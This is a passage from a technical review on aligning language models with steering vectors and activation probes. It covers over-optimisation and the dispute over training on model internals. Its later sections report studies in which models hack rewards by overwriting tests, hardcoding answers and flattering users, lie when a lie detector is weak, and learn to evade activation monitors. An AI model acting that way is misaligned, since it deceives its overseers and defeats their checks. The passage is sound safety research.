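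Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a successful prompt does to the activations. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted, much as RAHF does with its two instructions. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally everywhere. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), therefore keeps one direction z but computes its strength from the current activation h:

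h_new = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z.

Training fits w, b and z so that the steered activations match those under the prompt. The gate can switch a push off in contexts where it isn't needed. Its value is never negative, so it can't reverse the push, and the length example would need two gates with opposite directions. Heyman and Vandeputte report that PSR compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

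*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with less favourable results. It compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using AxBench's 500 concepts. The two responses in each training pair answered the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, which removes the mismatch in AxBench's examples. The test measured whether the concept was present, as well as side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. No activation method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall.

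On the 9B model, the version of PSR that intervenes at all layers raised the concept score by 1.30 points, out of a possible 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. So PSR can do well on AxBench's three scores and still weaken abilities that AxBench doesn't test. Methods that learned their interventions generally had better trade-offs than methods that computed a direction without training.

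### When a vector pushes the wrong way

An average score can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions. They computed the difference between the mean activations for the two answers and added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured how fast the logit of the intended answer rose relative to that of the other answer as the strength increased.

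On several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs towards the wrong answer. Its effect also depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had randomised these labels in the training data. Balancing a surface cue in the training pairs therefore doesn't ensure that a vector works equally well for both versions of the cue.

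*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors computed from several kinds of prompt, with 250 training and 500 test examples for each kind. Every kind shifted the average answer in the intended direction, but 29 to 43 percent of individual answers moved the other way. The follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes the failures mainly to training difference vectors that point in inconsistent directions, rather than to differences in their length. The average cosine between these difference vectors and the resulting steering vector predicted how well steering would work.

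In the example about answer length, that cosine is 1 for the 70 percent of pairs with factual questions and −1 for the 30 percent with tutorials, where steering would fail. The average is 0.4. A low average in real data could also come from noisy labels, so it doesn't prove that a preference depends on context. But a developer can calculate it from the preference pairs alone, before steering anything.

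Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially with Qwen. Yang, Jiang and colleagues computed vectors from English data and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The answers often still expressed the intended concepts, but they lost more relevance and fluency.

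Multiple-choice questions and isolated concepts don't closely resemble what users ask for. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 style preferences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed each style's vector from answers to short general questions, written with and without that style, and tuned the vector's layer and strength on similar questions.

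Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest styles to produce with both models. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, so steering every token equally suits it badly. Many effects changed sharply when the researchers used the vectors for summaries and emails. Second-person narration and headed sections became much weaker, while tweet style became stronger. The two settings used different judges and scales, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

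Users often have several preferences at once. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two style vectors, the average expression of each style fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. The methods that kept the text most coherent scaled the vectors to equal length and then averaged them, but one style often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods produced text with little or no sign of the requested styles. A reward model or a DPO run can learn such combinations from examples that contain them, although the study did not test either.

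### Loss of fluency at high strength

In AxBench, raising the steering strength always made answers less relevant to the instruction. Past a certain strength, the text also becomes incoherent. Diaconescu (2026) added a difference of means to layers 16 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The responses had a perplexity of 7.7 without steering, 41 at strength 1.5 and 48,581 at strength 2.0, where the model repeated itself in loops.

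Diaconescu attributes the collapse to steering effects that compound as the model generates text. The model stores information about each token it has processed and uses it to generate later ones. Steering alters that stored information at every step, so each new token starts from a context that is further from normal text and is then steered again. Adding the vector at seven layers probably makes this worse. Steering only the prompt or the first few tokens would test the explanation, but Diaconescu leaves that to future work.

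A moderate steering strength can be harmless by comparison. At a strength of 0.6, accuracy on MMLU was 67.4 percent, compared with 66.8 percent without steering, a difference within the margin of error. A developer who tested only general knowledge at that strength would not see that the collapse was close.

### When people disagree

When people disagree about the same two responses to the same prompt, either method needs information about the user to favour the response that user prefers. If 60 percent prefer the short answer and 40 percent the long one, their difference vectors average (0, −0.4), and the direction favours short answers for everyone. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the same comparisons also favours the short answer, scoring it higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. Extra layers helped with tutorials, but they do not help here because nothing in the text indicates who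 is asking.

PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, keeps that information. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts, and rated responses from up to four language models. Diaconescu used PRISM to compare one direction for the whole population with directions for individual users.

The population direction was the average activation difference over 200 preference pairs. Diaconescu built each user's direction by mixing the same four vectors, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, with weights specific to that user. One set of weights measured how much of each property appeared in the responses a user disliked, and the other came from a Bradley-Terry model of 26,762 choices.

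The most relevant test measures how often steering raises the probability of a user's preferred response more than that of the rejected one. The dislike-based directions did so in 59.9 percent of 197 cases, the directions from the Bradley-Terry model in 55.3 percent and the population direction in 54.3 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the thesis doesn't show that individual directions predict preferences better. The 59.9 percent is also the best result among several steering strengths, and the Bradley-Terry model was fitted to PRISM's complete choice history, which probably included the test choices.

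Diaconescu also measured the gap in toxicity scores between the model's responses and the responses users preferred. The population direction at strength 0.6 reduced this gap by 24 percent, and this setting was the only one of 13 configurations whose improvement remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The best individual directions reduced the gap by 16 to 20 percent. The population figures come from a run on 100 prompts and the individual figures from a run on 200, so the reductions are not directly comparable.

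Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested individual directions as reward functions instead. They froze a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, took its final activation h for each response and fitted

r_u = h · V(w + δ_u).

V contains a few directions that all users share, w holds the population's weights on them, and δ_u is user u's deviation from those weights. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same direction.

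The researchers first checked that the method could find individual preferences where such preferences existed. They created artificial users who disagreed about 37 percent of the response pairs. One shared direction predicted 52 percent of choices, hardly better than guessing, while a user's own direction predicted 91 percent. The method also recovered opposing preferences they had planted in PRISM's activations.

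On the real preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment, a second dataset, the individual terms gave no reliable improvement. Removing them changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A shortage of data could explain this. *Drift* (2025) notes that PRISM has at most 50 examples per user, too few to build a dependable reward model for one person. But Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even for Community Alignment users with more than 200 pairs.

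Alternatively, the frozen features may not separate people's tastes. The underlying reward model learned from pooled preferences, which may have weakened features on which people disagree. Eldagla and colleagues caution that their result doesn't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or take another form.

Their shared direction improved on the reward model's original final layer, from 59.0 to 63.3 percent on PRISM and from 63.6 to 70.5 percent on Community Alignment. Unlike the original layer, it was fitted to those datasets, so the improvement shows the value of relevant data more than the value of the method.

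When they tried to replicate LoRe, an earlier method for personal reward models, they also found that the released code formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by formatting alone. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

### What each approach costs

The methods differ in what they require and how much of it. In the table, "new responses" means text the model must write during alignment.

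| Approach | Preference labels | What training adjusts | New responses | Needed in use | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Comparisons on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT | Reward model, value model and policy | Yes | Text access | Restore the old weights |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy or LoRA matrices | No | Text access | Restore the weights or remove LoRA |
| RAHF | Pairs for the teachers | Teachers, then LoRA matrices | No | Text access | Remove LoRA |
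| Probe as reward | About 1,000 for SparseRM | Small head, then the policy | Usually | Text access | Restore the old weights |
| Steering vector | From about 100 pairs | Nothing, or a few thousand numbers | No | Access to activations | Stop adding it |

The label counts don't include the judgments needed to tune a vector's layer and strength. Computing a vector may also require generated text. For example, Subbiah and colleagues generated 5,000 responses per preference and filtered them with another model.

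The synthetic examples in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 for one concept cost less than a cent. But GPT-4o-mini could write them only because the researchers could name the concept, and in that case a prompt may be enough, with no need for access to activations. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 93 tokens, which the model has to process with every request. For preferences that people can't describe, a small head such as SparseRM's, with 0.13 million parameters, is most attractive when few human comparisons are available.

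Steering vectors and LoRA matrices can both be removed, so steering's clearer advantage is that it needs less storage. At two bytes per number, a vector of length 4,096 takes about 8 kilobytes, so a company could store one for each of a million users in roughly 8 gigabytes. On PRISM and Community Alignment, however, per-user vectors have not yet reliably outperformed a single shared vector.

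## Whether a direction stays informative once a model is trained on it

Researchers usually test a preference probe on one fixed model. Training the model to score better on the probe changes the model, so the test result may no longer hold. The scores may improve because the model has stopped writing the responses people reject, or because it still writes them but now represents them differently.

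Suppose an activation has two entries, and the model writes an insult whenever their sum is large. Before training, the activation is (2, 0) when the model writes an insult and (0, 0) when it replies politely, so a probe that reads the first entry separates the two cases perfectly. Training the model to lower the probe's reading could move the insulting activations to (0, 0), which would stop the insults. It could also move them to (0, 2), where the probe reads 0 but the insults continue because the sum is still 2.

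Counting insults would reveal the difference here. Honesty is much harder to judge from outputs, which is why developers want a probe for it. Developers can also train a new probe on the changed model. In the bad case, the new probe would learn to read the second entry and work as well as the old one did before training. They can also run the same text through the model before and after training. If the old probe gives different readings, the representation has moved.

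### Over-optimisation in RLHF

Conventional reward models also become less reliable when a policy trains on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this over-optimisation at OpenAI in 2022. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

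As the proxy's score rose, the judge's score rose too, then levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the judge's scores well:

best-of-N sampling: d · (g − k·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (g − k·log d)

Here g is the early rate of improvement and k determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. For reinforcement learning with g = 1 and k = 0.4, the judge's score peaks at about 1.8, when the KL divergence is 20, and falls back to zero when it is 148. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty did not raise the judge's score at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was similar to stopping early.

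Newer models still exploit flawed rewards. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) introduces three environments in which Qwen3-4B does this, for instance by overwriting the tests that check its code or flattering users in medical chats.

In these cases the policy changes only the text, and the reward model still gives the same text the same score. In the insult example, the probe's reading changed even though the text did not. Whether training can cause this depends on how the probe is used in training.

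### Four ways of training on a probe

The most direct way to train on a direction is to add a probe's output to the loss and differentiate through it. If the probe gives a probability p = sigmoid(w·h + b) that a response is bad, and the loss includes λp, the gradient of that term with respect to the activation h is λp(1 − p)w. Every update then pushes the activation against w, regardless of how the text changes. RAHF also sends gradients through the activations, but its target is a whole activation rather than one probe's score.

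Reinforcement learning can instead use the probe as a reward, read from the policy's own activations. The reward R then depends on the policy's weights as well as on the response y, so the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

average of R · ∇log π(y | x) + average of ∇R.

The first part makes high-scoring responses more probable. The second would change the activations so that the same response scores higher. PPO and GRPO treat R as a fixed number and omit the second part, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that Sinha and colleagues cited. Activations can still drift as a side effect of other changes to the weights. But all the responses in a batch come from the same weights, so the algorithm never compares two sets of weights to keep the one with better readings.

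The probe can be applied to a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy writes the text, the copy processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations, so the policy can affect the reward only through what it writes. Conventional RLHF has the same arrangement, since the reward model is a separate network that the policy cannot alter.

Researchers can also use the probe to label preference pairs once, before training, and then run DPO on them. The probe never scores the policy's later outputs, so the policy can't learn by trial and error which responses the probe scores wrongly. It can still learn any errors in the labels.

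### Toxicity probes before and after training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested both labelling in advance and training with gradients through the probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without preference training, reply to toxic online comments, and a text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They then trained linear probes, on 500 examples each, to predict that label from the layer 20 activations averaged over the reply.

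For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each comment. The reply with the lowest toxicity score became the chosen response, and the one with the highest became the rejected response. The scores came from the text classifier in one run, a single probe in another and the average of ten probes in a third. For SFT, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, with the probe's output added to the loss as a penalty. A developer might do this to train a model on unfiltered data without making it more toxic.

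The toxicity rate in the table is the share of the model's replies that the text classifier labeled toxic, measured on 100 test prompts. It was 0.23 before DPO and 0.22 before SFT. The AUC columns show how well three groups of probes detected toxic replies after training: those used in training, those held out from it, and new ones that Wehner and Fritz trained on the changed model.

| Training | Toxicity rate | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
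|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO reduced toxicity whichever method labelled the pairs. Labelling with the text classifier beat labelling with the single probe by only three replies, and the same classifier also measured the outcome. The probe that labelled the pairs still had an AUC of 0.977 after training, so using a probe for labelling does not necessarily make it uninformative.

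Toxicity became harder to detect after training on the text classifier's pairs, even though no probe was involved. Even retrained probes reached only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after training on one probe's pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe-labelled pairs helps preserve the features the probe uses, because those features distinguish chosen from rejected replies. Any such effect would be indirect, since the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of text in both cases.

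The gap could also have simpler explanations. The model trained on the classifier's pairs wrote the fewest toxic replies, so a new probe had fewer toxic examples to learn from, and those that remained may have been borderline. If the AUCs were computed on the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates, that run had only about 11 toxic replies, few enough for a gap of this size to arise by chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single seed and describe their results as noisy.

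The ten probes pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, although they were all trained on the same kind of label. Many directions can therefore detect toxicity in this model, and training that makes one of them useless may leave others working.

The SFT results are closer to the bad case in the insult example. SFT computes the penalty on fixed training text, so the model can lower it only by representing the same comments differently, not by writing something else. The penalty reduced toxicity from 0.38 to 0.35, again a difference of three replies. In a separate comparison, Wehner and Fritz used ten probes and raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000. Toxicity stayed between 0.32 and 0.42, compared with 0.40 without a penalty, and did not fall steadily as the weight rose.

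The probe used in SFT still had an AUC of 0.942, and a retrained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the probe's scores on both toxic and harmless text, which would leave their order mostly unchanged. Suppose the scores of toxic replies fall from 5 to 1 and those of harmless replies fall from 2 to −2. The AUC is 1 before and after, but an alarm set to go off at 3.5 would no longer detect the toxic replies. A developer who relies on a fixed threshold therefore has to recalibrate it after training, even if the AUC is still high.

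### RLFR's frozen copy

RLFR, a method from Prasad and colleagues, rewards a model for retracting or correcting its false claims. It uses a frozen copy of the model to compute the reward, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward by representing a false correction as true.

The copy need not add much computation. An algorithm with a KL penalty already runs every response through a frozen reference model, which is often the same network as the copy, so a probe could read the activations from that pass.

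Prasad and colleagues found that the probes also worked on the policy's own activations after training. They attribute this to the shared starting point, since reinforcement learning had not changed the policy's representations enough to make the old probes useless. The complete system depends on this transfer because it uses the probes to choose the best of 32 interventions when the trained policy runs. Without that choice, the interventions were worse and the total reduction in hallucinations was slightly smaller.

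This is encouraging, but the task made it easy for the policy to earn reward honestly, because a model can retract a claim it has low confidence in, and correct retractions score well. The probes might not have transferred as well if false corrections had earned more reward than honest ones.

A frozen copy's activations are a fixed function of the text, so the reward is too. The policy can't alter that function, though it can still over-optimise the reward by finding text that the copy scores too highly. The disadvantage is that the copy's activations don't reflect what the policy learns during training. If the policy learns a new fact and then writes something that contradicts it, the copy's activations can't show that the policy had learned the fact. Using a frozen copy therefore loses part of the main attraction of probing a policy, which is that its activations might reveal something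 the text does not.

### When lie detectors make models honest

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where dishonesty is rewarded. They created 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, one truthful answer and one that contradicts the background. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app's recommendations. According to the system's log, the app recently showed unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer is that there have been no incidents.

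The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, which was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in most experiments. Cundy and Gleave trained it on the 5 percent of examples that had true labels. For the rest, they simulated annotators who scored an undetected lie at 2 points, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such annotators prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12 percent of the time (the paper gives the second figure as 5 percent).

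The researchers ran DPO directly on the resulting pairs. For GRPO, they first trained an ordinary reward model on the pairs, so the detector itself was never used as the reward. During GRPO training, the model could generate new answers, which the reward model then scored. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the deceptive answers, and its labels matched human labels 91 percent of the time.

The outcome depended on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. The GRPO policy's answers were deceptive 8 percent of the time when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, and 93 percent of the time when it caught 57 percent. Deception rose abruptly as detection fell, exceeding 85 percent once the detector caught less than about three-quarters of lies. With DPO, deception changed gradually and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. It was 15 percent when the detector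 caught 82 percent of lies.

A policy would not have gained by lying at random against a detector this good. An undetected lie scores 2 points and a detected one loses 1, so if the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. This exceeds the 1 point for a truthful answer only if t is below one-third. GRPO led to lying even at much higher detection rates, so the policy must have learned to favour lies that the detector would miss. DPO gave the policy little opportunity to learn this because it used only one stored pair for each question.

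Deception also depended on the KL penalty. Under GRPO with a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. The coefficient mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies, and it made no significant difference under DPO.

This fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Under this formula, an error that is rare in the reference model can become more common than correct answers if it earns a higher reward and the penalty is weak. Suppose the reference model writes 1,000 truthful answers for every lie that the detector would miss, and the lie earns 1 point more than a truthful answer. The ratio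 of missed lies to truthful answers then grows by a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so missed lies would outnumber truthful answers by 22 to 1. At β = 0.2 it is about 148, so there would be one missed lie for about every seven truthful answers.

Detection rates depend on how many false alarms a developer accepts. When the detector wrongly flagged one truthful answer in 1,000, it caught about 68 percent of lies, and when it flagged one in 100, it caught about 91 percent. That increase was enough to move GRPO from producing mostly deceptive policies to producing mostly honest ones.

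The detector read the original model's activations throughout, so the policy could evade it only through its choice of text, as in ordinary over-optimisation. The direction was still somewhat informative, because many of the deceptive policy's answers scored below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have flagged them, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

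Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception. All the models had learned to be honest in earlier training, and the results come from a single dataset with simulated annotators. The experiment did not measure how useful an answer was apart from its truth.

### Deception probes in reinforcement learning

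Taufeeque and colleagues used deception probes in the reward. They trained four models on programming tasks where a model could cheat by hardcoding the answer to a test it could see. When the probe and KL penalties were both large enough, the models stayed honest and passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. With weaker penalties, some still cheated without triggering the probe.

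They also found that a direction can become less informative even when nobody trains on it. After ordinary reinforcement learning on these tasks, with no probe in the reward, the AUC of general deception probes at recognising hardcoded solutions fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Training new general probes afterwards did not restore it, but a probe trained on examples of hardcoding reached an AUC of 1.00. The model still represented hardcoding linearly, but no longer as a kind of deception. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase the drift.

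The models' stated opinions moved the same way. Before training, 10 to 40 percent of their responses called hardcoding acceptable, and afterwards 45 to 65 percent did. This joint change is better evidence that the models' beliefs changed than a shift in activations alone. It also means that retraining the probe for a preference direction helps only if the new labels cover the behaviour in question.

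*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 project, tested a similar penalty on programming problems where the model could tamper with its own evaluation. A probe that was about 80 percent accurate during training eliminated the cheating in every run. It did better than a monitor that used the true labels with errors added to lower its accuracy to 90 percent. The researchers suspect that the probe also detected early signs of cheating. In a minority of runs, they saw hints that the model was learning to avoid the monitor. Other researchers have rewarded models for evading activation monitors, and some models learned to do so.

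Accuracy alone doesn't predict whether a probe will stay informative once a model is trained on it. An 80 percent accurate probe was enough for one task, while training with a detector that caught 70 percent of lies led to widespread deception in another. The result also depends on how much the policy gains from the probe's mistakes and how easily training finds them.

### The dispute over training on model internals

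Interpretability researchers develop probes partly to check whether a model is behaving well for the right reasons. Some people in AI safety think nobody should use such tools in training, because a tool used to train a model is no longer an independent check on it. The LessWrong post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement of this objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

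Zvi Mowshowitz gave the practice its usual name, "the most forbidden technique", in 2025. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes him as saying that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tools for inspecting that process. Otherwise, he argues, the model learns to defeat the tools, and developers can no longer see its behaviour where they most need to. He was writing mainly about the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, but critics apply the argument to activations too.

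Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to such criticism in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Some properties might even be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected a test. He says that nobody knows how much these methods damage interpretability tools and that experiments could measure this, but he does not claim that frontier developers should adopt the methods now.

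A commenter on the post objected that if training on outputs hides a problem, investigators can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but if training on activations hides it, they have nothing left to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that when one linear probe fails, a non-linear probe or a probe for another concept may still work. The evidence on toxicity and hardcoding gives him some support, since new probes worked well after training in both cases. But researchers could also label these behaviours from the text. Without such labels, they could not retrain a probe or notice that it had failed.

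The same commenter worried that developers tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone shows otherwise. He thought they would probably adopt a probe that appeared to stop cheating without using a second, independent detector to confirm that it had. Nanda expected the engineering effort to delay adoption, but another commenter thought the changes would take a few days at most.

Nanda also remarked that RLHF already trains models against something very like a probe, the reward model's linear head, apparently without great harm to interpretability. But RLHF never scores the policy's own activations, so it is closer to training against a probe on a frozen copy of the model than against a probe on the policy itself. Its record is therefore little evidence that methods that do score the policy's activations would be similarly harmless.

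People who accept some training on internals disagree about which kind is safest. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that training with gradients through a probe will fail, because slightly rotating one representation is easier than changing a complicated behaviour. Reinforcement learning should do better if the probe starts out accurate. If a model writes 32 responses and the probe flags 16 as cheating, few of the other 16 will be cheating, so training will mostly reinforce honest responses. The discussion below the post ranks a probe on a frozen copy of the model above a probe on the policy being trained, and ranks an architecture that separates a model's beliefs from its values above both.

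The argument about the 32 responses assumes that honest responses earn about as much as missed lies, and it can fail when they don't. In Cundy and Gleave's results, when missed lies earned twice as much, GRPO found and reinforced them even though they were a minority at the start. Nanda makes the related point that an intervention is likely to hold only if it is harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn. RLFR's policy could earn its reward by making honest retractions, whereas lying could earn more in Cundy and Gleave's setup.

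A commenter on Nanda's post made the opposite prediction. He expected gradients through a probe to break only that probe, and reinforcement learning to defeat many probes at once. No experiment here compares the two methods on the same model, task and probe, and Wehner and Fritz's comparison of DPO with SFT does not include reinforcement learning.

Retraining the probe during training would keep the reward accurate as the model changes, but Nanda expects that doing this repeatedly would eventually teach the model representations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably still train a new one that works after training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to how often models ended up honest, so in their setting it would have added that risk for little benefit.

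Steven Byrnes takes a narrower position in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward version of this training for language models, but he thinks human brains do something similar safely enough to deserve study. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so their reward depends on a belief. In his account, that reward changes what they want without directly rewriting the belief, whereas a language model stores both in the same weights. Even if the two were kept separate, he adds, a plan that happens to escape detection could still earn reward and become more common.

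*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes conditions for training on interpretability tools instead of a ban. Its main concern is that each round of training removes the bad behaviour the tools can detect while new bad behaviour appears, so that over many rounds only the undetectable kind survives. It therefore recommends that developers evaluate the last version of the model from before any such training, trust the new version no more than that one, and make both equally available to the public.

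This dispute matters less for tone, format and helpfulness, which make up much of preference alignment. Nanda sees little danger in using internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture. If training ruins a probe for politeness, people can still judge politeness by reading the replies. Honesty and harmlessness are harder cases because a developer may want to use the same direction as both a reward and a safety check. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.
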